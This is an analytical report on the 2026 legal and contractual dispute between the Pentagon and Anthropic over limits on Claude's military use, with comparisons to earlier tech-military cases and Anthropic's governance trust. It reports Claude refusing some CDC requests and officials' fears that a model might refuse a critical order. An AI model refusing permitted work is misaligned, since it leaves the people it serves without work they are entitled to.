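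The Pentagon also cannot avoid the problem by keeping a version it has already tested, because that version will soon be outdated. Anthropic must train each replacement, so the armed forces have to trust the company again every time. Michael warned in a memorandum of 2 March that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Testing can only partly assure a government that a model will follow orders. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers at a July hearing described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque". A model could pass ten thousand trial runs and still refuse a critical order, and a supplier that objected to the order would have the motive and the means to make the model refuse it.

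Officials could also point to specific incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Michael also described a meeting on 4 December at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander whose radar shows incoming missiles wouldn't have time to make that call. After the executive's question about the operation abroad, Michael wondered whether Anthropic might make its software stop working.

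The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the appeals case, makes the argument from public accountability. It also argues, on practical grounds, that a supplier that can alter or withhold important technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend to sabotage anything.

These reasons make a good case for keeping Claude out of systems that direct weapons or forces. Cancelling Anthropic's own contract might not be enough to do that, since contractors could still build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon. But the same reasons don't justify making a company that produces army boots stop using Claude for its accounts.

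Some of the evidence is weaker than it appears. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and it was buying such models from Anthropic's competitors. Hegseth had also offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed the any-lawful-use clause, although signing would not have reduced Anthropic's ability to alter a future model.

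The government's own conduct raises further doubts about how urgent the threat was. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. In April, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. A military may have to rely on a supplier it distrusts until it finds a better one. But that would be a reason to replace Anthropic gradually, which fits poorly with a claim that the threat was too urgent for the usual notice.

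### The California ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. In California it challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Lin first considered Anthropic's free speech claim. To prove unlawful retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the law protected its speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for them. Lin found that motive in the government's own statements. In his post, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown when Anthropic began acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

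The government then had to prove that it would have imposed the same penalties anyway. It argued that it would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed. The two bans had been in place for two years, and nobody in government had recorded a concern about Anthropic as a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. The government's lawyers had also told the court that they feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. Lin reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by signing.

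When the government acts as an employer or a party to a contract, courts apply a test that gives it more freedom to react to speech. Lin held that this test did not apply, because ordering all agencies and contractors to shun a company goes well beyond ending a contract. Lin added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

Fair procedure under the Constitution also required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing penalties that damaged its reputation and business. The government had shown no urgency that would justify skipping this step.

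Finally, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples. The Pentagon had not explained how Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not do so. The law allows a designation only when no milder measure is reasonably available, but there was no mention in the record of any that Hegseth had considered. Lin also found that no law authorised the ban on contractors, which she called a "secondary boycott".

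The government won on a few points. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded the President's constitutional powers, and ruled for some agencies that had taken no relevant action or only temporary steps. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can also still choose any AI supplier.

### The appeals court's ruling

The designation under the 2018 Act had meanwhile stayed in force, and on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend it. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

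On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both had expressed doubts about Anthropic's attempt to block the designation at the hearing in May, when Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The result depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Under the 2018 Act, a supply-chain risk exists if any person may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny or otherwise manipulate its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The majority considered this manipulation, even if the company's intentions are noble, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

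With this reading, the majority also answered Anthropic's best factual argument, that it could not alter a model the Pentagon was already using. Before the hearing, the court had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Jones Walker, a law firm, suggested that the designation would lose its technical basis if the judges accepted Anthropic's argument, as Lin had. The majority focused instead on what Anthropic does before delivery, reasoning that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

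The majority then dealt with Anthropic's other objections:

- **Milder measures.** Hegseth did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude one by one. Given the delay and expense of doing so, Hegseth could make "a clean break".
- **Notice.** The 2018 Act normally requires notice before an exclusion, but allows a delay in urgent cases. Even if the Pentagon was wrong to claim urgency, the mistake was harmless. It sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, considered the company's reply and refused on 3 June to change its mind.
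- **Fair procedure.** Because the Pentagon needed to move quickly, it could give Anthropic its chance to respond after the exclusion.
- **Free speech.** The law protects Anthropic's advocacy, but that advocacy did not cause the exclusion.

On the last point, the majority relied on the timing of the Pentagon's action. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the argument at length. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. After Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating and acted only when Anthropic refused the clause.

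The two rulings do not formally conflict, because they concern different laws. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252, which has a narrower definition. But the judges disagreed about why the government had acted, even though they were judging the same officials in the same week.

Each court is partly right. Hegseth's ultimatum strongly supports the appeals court's view, because it made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted the clause. Anthropic's essays and interviews had not led to a designation. Lin's evidence better explains why the response was so severe. A government worried only about a contract term would have had little reason to tell the Treasury to stop using Claude, or to announce the penalty on social media before making the legal findings.

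The appeals court's account matters more for understanding the government's leverage. If the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, then the designation made the consequences of refusing worse, and any developer could avoid them by signing.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk.

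Bot Mutiny quotes the main steps of Henderson's argument. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judges often read a general word in the light of the specific words around it, so Henderson took "manipulate" to mean a similarly hostile act, done deliberately and deceptively. Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow, and Henderson did not think the law covered "honest and upfront enforcement" of such restrictions. Henderson decided the case on this ground and therefore did not rule on the question of free speech.

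Henderson also considered the next supplier. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

That warning applies well beyond the two bans in this dispute. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading each of them manipulates its product. The Pentagon must still determine in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted a fairly brief justification on both points, so these conditions may do little to restrain a determined official.

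Critics have focused on the ruling's breadth. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. If they are, outsiders will find it even harder to learn what large customers have asked for.

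On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was apparently still pending then, so the designation remained in force.

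### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the penalties, if left fully in place, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-connected clients by 50% to 100%. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars".

That forecast far exceeds what the Pentagon itself paid. Suppose "multiple billions" means only $2 billion and Anthropic keeps half of each dollar, as in the earlier example. The penalties would cost Anthropic $1 billion a year in margin, while the Pentagon's direct payments of $100 million a year would bring in $50 million in margin. On these assumptions, about 95% of the Pentagon's leverage came from the harm it could do to Anthropic's other business.

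Anthropic lost some business. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that work was unrelated to defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and investors raised similar concerns. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.

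Anthropic's revenue nevertheless more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, with the designation under the 2018 Act in force throughout. In March, a $2 billion loss would have looked alarming next to the company's 2025 revenue, but by the third quarter it was taking in that much every 11 days.

This growth is good evidence that Anthropic could survive exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. It is much weaker evidence about the ban on contractors, because Lin blocked the ban after four weeks. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the US military, Anthropic might have lost nearly half its sales and most of its computing power. So the company's forecast may have been reasonable for penalties that mostly never took effect.

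Anthropic's shortage of computing power probably softened the blow as well, since it could resell whatever capacity departing contractors freed.

The appeals ruling may still lose Anthropic further business. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. The designation does not require contractors to stop using them for work unrelated to the Pentagon, but a company-wide ban may be simpler than tracking where staff use Claude.

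Anthropic refused despite an explicit threat from a customer able to carry it out. Either its leaders thought keeping the two bans was worth the expected loss, or they expected the courts to block the worst of the penalties, in which case they would have been partly right. A smaller developer, without the money for two federal lawsuits or enough growth to make up for a lost market, might well have signed.

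### Controlling the release of new models

The government can also pressure a developer as its regulator, even if it buys nothing from the developer. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, describes three ways the government used this power over new models in June 2026.

An executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly does not require a licence. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (probably Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched that month). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited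 the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The Lawfare article describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A developer that knows the government can pull a model from the market has a strong reason to cooperate with a formally voluntary scheme.

Three facts give some grounds for suspecting a link between the export controls and the contract dispute. In February, Trump had threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic, although that threat concerned its conduct during the phase-out. On 3 June, nine days before the controls, Hegseth had refused to reconsider the designation. The government also compelled Anthropic, which had refused the clause, whereas it made a request of OpenAI, which had accepted an agreement.

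The case against a link is somewhat stronger. OpenAI faced restrictions too, even though it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Powerful new models also give a government security reasons to intervene that are unrelated to any contract. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, while it was still refusing the clause and suing the Pentagon. If officials had withdrawn the models to make Anthropic accept the clause, they gave up their best bargaining tool without getting what they wanted.

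A document showing why the Commerce Department acted, or what Anthropic agreed to before 1 July, would be better evidence. The government has not made such evidence easy to get. In November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reported that officials were withholding details of how the voluntary framework works.

The two kinds of power can reinforce each other even if no one deliberately links them. A developer negotiating with the Pentagon in 2027 will know that another part of the same government can delay its next model, and may soften its terms without being threatened. Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, so a delay of a few months to a new model could cost the company more than its whole Pentagon contract was worth.

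## Earlier disputes in cloud, satellite and defence contracting

Governments had argued with technology companies over the use of their products long before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The earlier cases concern drone footage, cloud storage, satellite images and satellite internet, and most happened long enough ago for their consequences to be known. The military customers in Google's and Microsoft's disputes supplied, or promised, well under 1% of each company's revenue, so dependence on those customers for revenue cannot explain what either company did.

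### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. According to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the contract was part of a major push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell to the government. Google expected to make hundreds of millions of dollars from Maven, and the work was reportedly tied to a cloud contract worth billions (Johnson, *The End of Project Maven at Google*, 2018). Even $500 million a year would have been less than 0.5% of the $111 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2017.

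Google's staff learned of the contract in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter of protest (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018), and dozens resigned. On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in March 2019. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to the Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Google still promised to honour the contract until it ended.

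Under the earlier test for leverage, the protest raised C, what Google stood to lose by going along with the customer, above what it expected to lose by leaving. Google had no published ban on such work when it signed the contract. It published one on 7 June in its AI principles, which ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Kelleher (2018) says the principles resulted from months of internal debate over Maven. They still allowed Google to work for the armed forces, and The Intercept (2018) reported that executives had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

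That October, Google withdrew its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing the new principles (Detrick 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). It also objected to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier. Google might well have lost to a larger cloud company, so it may have given up little by withdrawing.

The Pentagon easily found other suppliers, since other technology giants had wanted the Maven work from the start (The Intercept, 2019). Palantir became the main supplier. In 2024 the Pentagon gave it a Maven contract worth up to $480 million and a year later raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The armed forces used Palantir's Maven system in the 2026 war against Iran, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

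Google's restraint did not last either. In 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. It dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025 and signed a new Pentagon AI contract in 2026. Nolan (2026) judges in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees' leverage now appears limited.

### Project Nimbus

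In April 2021 Israel chose Amazon and Google for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to its government and armed forces. *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners* (Orbach, 2021) reports that Microsoft, Oracle and IBM lost. With five companies competing, Israel could insist on its own terms. A Google lawyer had warned colleagues that the company would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government".

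The expected revenue was small for Google. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* reports that Google expected $1.26 billion over seven years, including $525 million from the defence ministry. That is about $180 million a year, or 0.07% of Google's 2021 sales. A more optimistic internal estimate, which included sales to Israeli banks and companies, was $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, or about 0.25% of 2021 sales per year.

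But Google's cloud business was struggling to compete with Amazon's and Microsoft's, and Nimbus gave it credibility with other military and intelligence customers. As with OpenAI's ban on military use, the prospect of new business seems to have mattered more than dependence on an existing customer.

+972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published the most detailed account of the terms in October 2025, which The Wire reprinted. The journalists drew on leaked Israeli Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. They report three unusual provisions:

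- Israel may use any service it likes, provided it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.
- Google and Amazon may not suspend or restrict Israel's use, even if that use breaks their terms of service or they later change their policies. A company that does so faces legal action and heavy financial penalties.
- If a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israel's data and to keep the order secret, the company must alert Israel with a coded payment. An order from the United States, whose dialling code is 1, would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels.

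The first provision is an any-lawful-use clause under Israeli law. The second prevents the seller from leaving, which goes further than anything the Pentagon is known to have obtained from an AI developer. Israeli officials wanted it partly because they feared that employees or shareholders would push the companies to cut Israel off, much as Google's staff had pushed Google to cut off the Pentagon three years earlier.

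The companies dispute parts of this account. Google says the ministries using Nimbus agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, a position The Intercept (2024) also reports. Google and Amazon both deny evading their legal obligations, and Israel's Finance Ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless.

The New York Times also reports, from internal Google documents, that Israel accepted Google's right to suspend customers who broke its rules. This seems to contradict the leaked contract, but the right may have little practical effect. According to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements must be resolved in the way that most favours the customer. In its own review, Google treated its acceptable use policy as a rule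 against things like computer viruses and sexual images. Google might therefore be able to suspend an office for spreading a virus, but not an intelligence agency for storing intercepted calls.

Israel has also publicly supported the stricter reading. When reporters asked in 2021 whether the companies could shut down services, Zviel Ganz, a Finance Ministry lawyer, said the tender did not allow it (Data Center Dynamics).

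Before Google bid for the Israeli contract, its staff warned that it would have "very limited visibility" into Israel's use of the service. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military and writing Google's AI principles into the contract. Google had withheld such tools from sensitive customers in other countries, but it did not do so in Israel, and Israel did not accept the principles as contract terms.

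Google's public pledge on surveillance stayed online for almost four more years. Its readers had no way of knowing that Google had signed a contract that might prevent it from enforcing the pledge.

Some employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at two Google offices in April 2024. Police arrested nine, and Google dismissed about 50 workers. Their demand was much more expensive than the Maven protesters' had been, because Google could let Maven expire but would probably have had to pay the penalties for leaving Nimbus early. Israel can also extend the Nimbus contract to as long as 23 years.

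### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft reportedly lost the Nimbus competition partly because Google and Amazon were willing to accept Israel's conditions. Microsoft kept selling to Israel's defence ministry under separate contracts, to which its standard terms applied. The Associated Press found a three-year contract from 2021 worth $133 million, which made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. The contract was worth about $44 million a year, or roughly 0.02% of Microsoft's revenue.

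In May 2025, Microsoft announced that an internal review, with help from an outside firm, had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025). On 6 August the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company opened a second review.

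Because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, the investigators examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages rather than the ministry's files. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including its claims that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

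A cloud provider can tell from billing records that a customer stores a lot of data, but not whether it is phone calls or payroll files. Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing calls since 2022, and Microsoft acted only after people inside the unit had spoken to journalists. Microsoft's headquarters may also have known less than its Israeli staff. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli managers had been open about the ministry's activities, and that the head of the Israeli office and several other managers then left.

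Sources told the Guardian that the unit's archive, as much as 8,000 terabytes, appeared to have left the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft cut off the services. They said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud, according to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*. Amazon did not respond to questions about the plan. Israeli officials told local media that the unit had backed up its data and lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the reported timing of the move supports their account.

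Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, sees the case as evidence that companies can limit state surveillance, but warns that security agencies may respond by avoiding private suppliers. So far Israel seems instead to have moved towards private suppliers that promised not to cut off its access. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. It expected the ministry to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year, mainly for simple products such as desktop software.

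Microsoft changed its procedures. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises better reviews before it signs national security contracts, a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances abroad, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. If Microsoft is unwilling to inspect what customers store, reviewing a contract before signing it may be more useful than investigating later.

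The Israeli military also bought OpenAI's models through Azure. The Associated Press found that the military's use of Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military. This statement was consistent with the sales because the military's contract was with Microsoft.

### Satellite images of Afghanistan and Ukraine

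Governments sometimes want a seller to be stricter with its other customers. In 1999 Space Imaging launched Ikonos, a satellite that could photograph objects about a metre across. The company accepted "shutter control", which allows the US government to censor commercial images in wartime (UPI, 2001). News organisations considered this unconstitutional. A broadcasters' association promised to go to court the first time the government used the power (Nieman Reports, *Coverage of Terrorism*).

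When the bombing of Afghanistan began in October 2001, the government avoided that fight by buying exclusive rights to all Ikonos images of the war zone. The Pentagon's mapping agency paid $1,912,500 a month (Aviation Week's *SHUTTER CONTROL*), plus $20 for each square kilometre of imagery it took, and Space Imaging agreed not to sell or release the images to anyone else (AFCEA). FlightGlobal gives a top price of $3,000 for an image, so the monthly fee would have bought about 640 images at that price.

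The Pentagon had far sharper spy satellites, which suggests that it was paying largely to keep the images from others. It may also have needed the extra capacity, as Space Imaging claimed. Other buyers had few alternatives because the French government had barred the French company Spot Image from selling pictures of Afghanistan.

UPI described Space Imaging as "struggling", so the money would have been hard to refuse. The company told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the deal was "a sound business transaction". But its customer, the government, could have tried to block the same sales without paying anything. That regulatory power strengthened the government's position as a buyer, even though the government never used it.

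In 2025 the US government used its position as a buyer against an ally, Ukraine. It had paid for images from Maxar, an American satellite company, and let Ukraine view them through a government portal. In early March the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. Washington resumed intelligence sharing on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted a proposed 30-day ceasefire. Maxar had not changed its rules, and said customers decide how to share the images they buy. Ukraine could have bought images directly, but it had relied on access that the US government paid for and could withdraw.

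### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX was in a much stronger position as the seller of Starlink, its satellite internet service. It sent terminals to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian troops soon depended on them. No other company could offer a comparable service. SpaceX also paid part of the cost, so it had little to lose financially by refusing a request from Ukraine.

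In September 2022 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused an emergency request to switch on Starlink coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using it to control drones. SpaceX could enforce these limits because it ran the network and could restrict service by place or type of use.

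The terms for using Starlink in Ukraine changed once a government was paying for it. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not fund the service there indefinitely, and estimated that the next twelve months would cost nearly $400 million. Musk soon said that SpaceX would keep paying, but in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed a contract for Starlink in Ukraine, without publishing the contract's terms. SpaceX also began selling Starshield, a version for governments. In a 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson writes that this arrangement let the US government decide how the military could use the service.

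Payment probably wasn't the only reason SpaceX gave up these decisions. Musk had faced fierce criticism over Crimea, and a company might be glad to let a government decide which attacks to support. The change also gave Washington influence over Ukraine. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink while seeking a deal on the country's minerals. Musk called the report false.

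### What carries over to AI models

The buyer's alternatives explain these outcomes better than the amount it paid.

| Case | Where else the buyer could go | Whose terms governed the use | What the buyer lost when the seller objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Several rivals wanted the work | The contract's, as Google had no published ban | One supplier, after the contract ended |
| Project Nimbus | Four other bidders, before it signed | Israel's | Nothing, as the sellers reportedly cannot suspend service |
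| Unit 8200 | Amazon and Google | Microsoft's | Some services, after the data had apparently moved |
| Images of Afghanistan | Its own spy satellites | The Pentagon's | Nothing, as the seller accepted the money |
| Starlink | No comparable network | SpaceX's, then partly the Pentagon's | Coverage near Crimea and some control of drones |

One company's refusal did little to stop the work when a rival was willing to do it. The same thing happened in February 2026, when xAI and OpenAI reached agreements with the Pentagon while Anthropic refused. Refusing can still be worthwhile for a company that does not want to take part, and it may delay the customer or raise the customer's costs. But a developer can prevent a use altogether only if its competitors also refuse or cannot match its product.

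Like the sellers in these earlier disputes, AI developers have trouble seeing what their customers do. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks, much as Google expected to see little of Israel's work on Nimbus. An AI developer that knows only how many tokens a customer uses is in roughly the same position as Microsoft's investigators. It could notice a sudden jump in translation work, but could not tell whether the customer was translating equipment manuals or intercepted calls.

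Long contracts can also delay the effect of policy changes. If the leaked Nimbus terms are accurate, a much stricter usage policy from Google would not change what Israel may do until the contract ends. Anthropic's government terms are similar but milder, generally delaying policy revisions for the length of an order. A two-year agreement limits the problem, but if a customer can extend its agreement for decades, later improvements to the developer's rules could be almost irrelevant to that customer.

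The comparison partly fails because a storage server will hold any file, whereas an AI model can be trained to refuse some tasks. The model may keep refusing them even under a Nimbus-style promise never to suspend service. Starlink is the closest of the five cases to an AI model in this respect, because SpaceX could block a particular use and leave the rest of the service running.

Buying exclusive rights to a leading AI model would also be far more expensive. The Pentagon kept Ikonos images of a whole war zone off the market for less than $2 million a month, but Anthropic's customers now pay the company billions of dollars a month. A government that wanted to keep a leading model from everyone else would more likely use its legal powers, as the Commerce Department did in June.

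Updates matter even more, because a copy of an AI model soon becomes outdated. This gives AI developers a continuing influence over their customers that Microsoft lacked. Unit 8200 could move its archive to Amazon's servers, where the recordings would be just as useful.

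## Boards and trusts that do not depend on sales

Google's employees pushed the company out of Project Maven but could not end its work on Project Nimbus, so staff protest is an unreliable check on large customers' influence. A developer could instead leave some decisions to people who gain nothing from a sale. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI.

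### The case for independent decision-makers

The argument for such bodies has three steps:

1. Managers who answer for revenue undervalue the cost of conceding to a customer.
2. People without a financial stake value that cost more accurately.
3. People without a financial stake should therefore decide what customers may do.

Suppose refusing a customer's request would cost a developer an expected $60 million. Conceding would cost it $40 million through resignations and lost trust, and would do another $50 million of harm to people outside the company. A manager who counts only the company's losses will concede, because conceding costs the company $20 million less. A trustee who also counts the harm to outsiders will refuse, because the total cost of conceding is $90 million.

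Managers have practical reasons to overlook some of the harm from loosening a rule for a customer. Losing the customer reduces next quarter's sales, while the harm may take years to appear and may fall on strangers. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The same test applies to a manager's willingness to refuse a customer, and some of Google's promised financing for Anthropic depends on Anthropic's revenue.

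The claim about managers fits sales staff better than founders. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the price in Anthropic's November share sale, that is about $20 billion each. Amodei's stake was presumably worth less in February, when he refused to sign the any-lawful-use clause, but it still gave him a strong reason to sign. The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens the personal motive, although a higher share price would also give them more to donate to charity.

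### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can cite that purpose to justify either rejecting or approving a profitable contract. Anthropic defended its 2024 intelligence exceptions on public-interest grounds.

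The company's share sale closed on 20 November, when Anthropic (2026) announced that the public had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Google, Microsoft and five companies in the chip industry bought shares privately at the same time. Anthropic now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the co-founders personally | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
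| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

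The general vote elects the other three directors, so the co-founders choose all three whenever they agree. If most of them cannot agree, the votes of their Class F share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg reports that the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven co-founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

Class N stock matters most for the influence of large business partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4% after the sale. If every share carried one vote, the two cloud companies would have had more than a quarter of the votes. They have none on general matters, although their supply and resale contracts still give them influence.

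The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

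### Who can overrule or change the trust

Critics doubted the trust's power well before the share sale. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. In June, Fortune (2026) described a legal paper that preferred Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust.

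*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter in force before the sale, found that shareholders could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Any power to end the trust against its will therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms.

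Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that, under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Customers and cloud partners have no part in that vote. But the founders own shares, as many employees presumably do, so the people who can overrule the trust have a financial stake that its trustees lack. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

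A vacancy can weaken the trust without anyone overruling it. In early October, one of its four board seats was empty, so the directors it had chosen did not hold a majority. There were three of them, alongside three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As loops points out, the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

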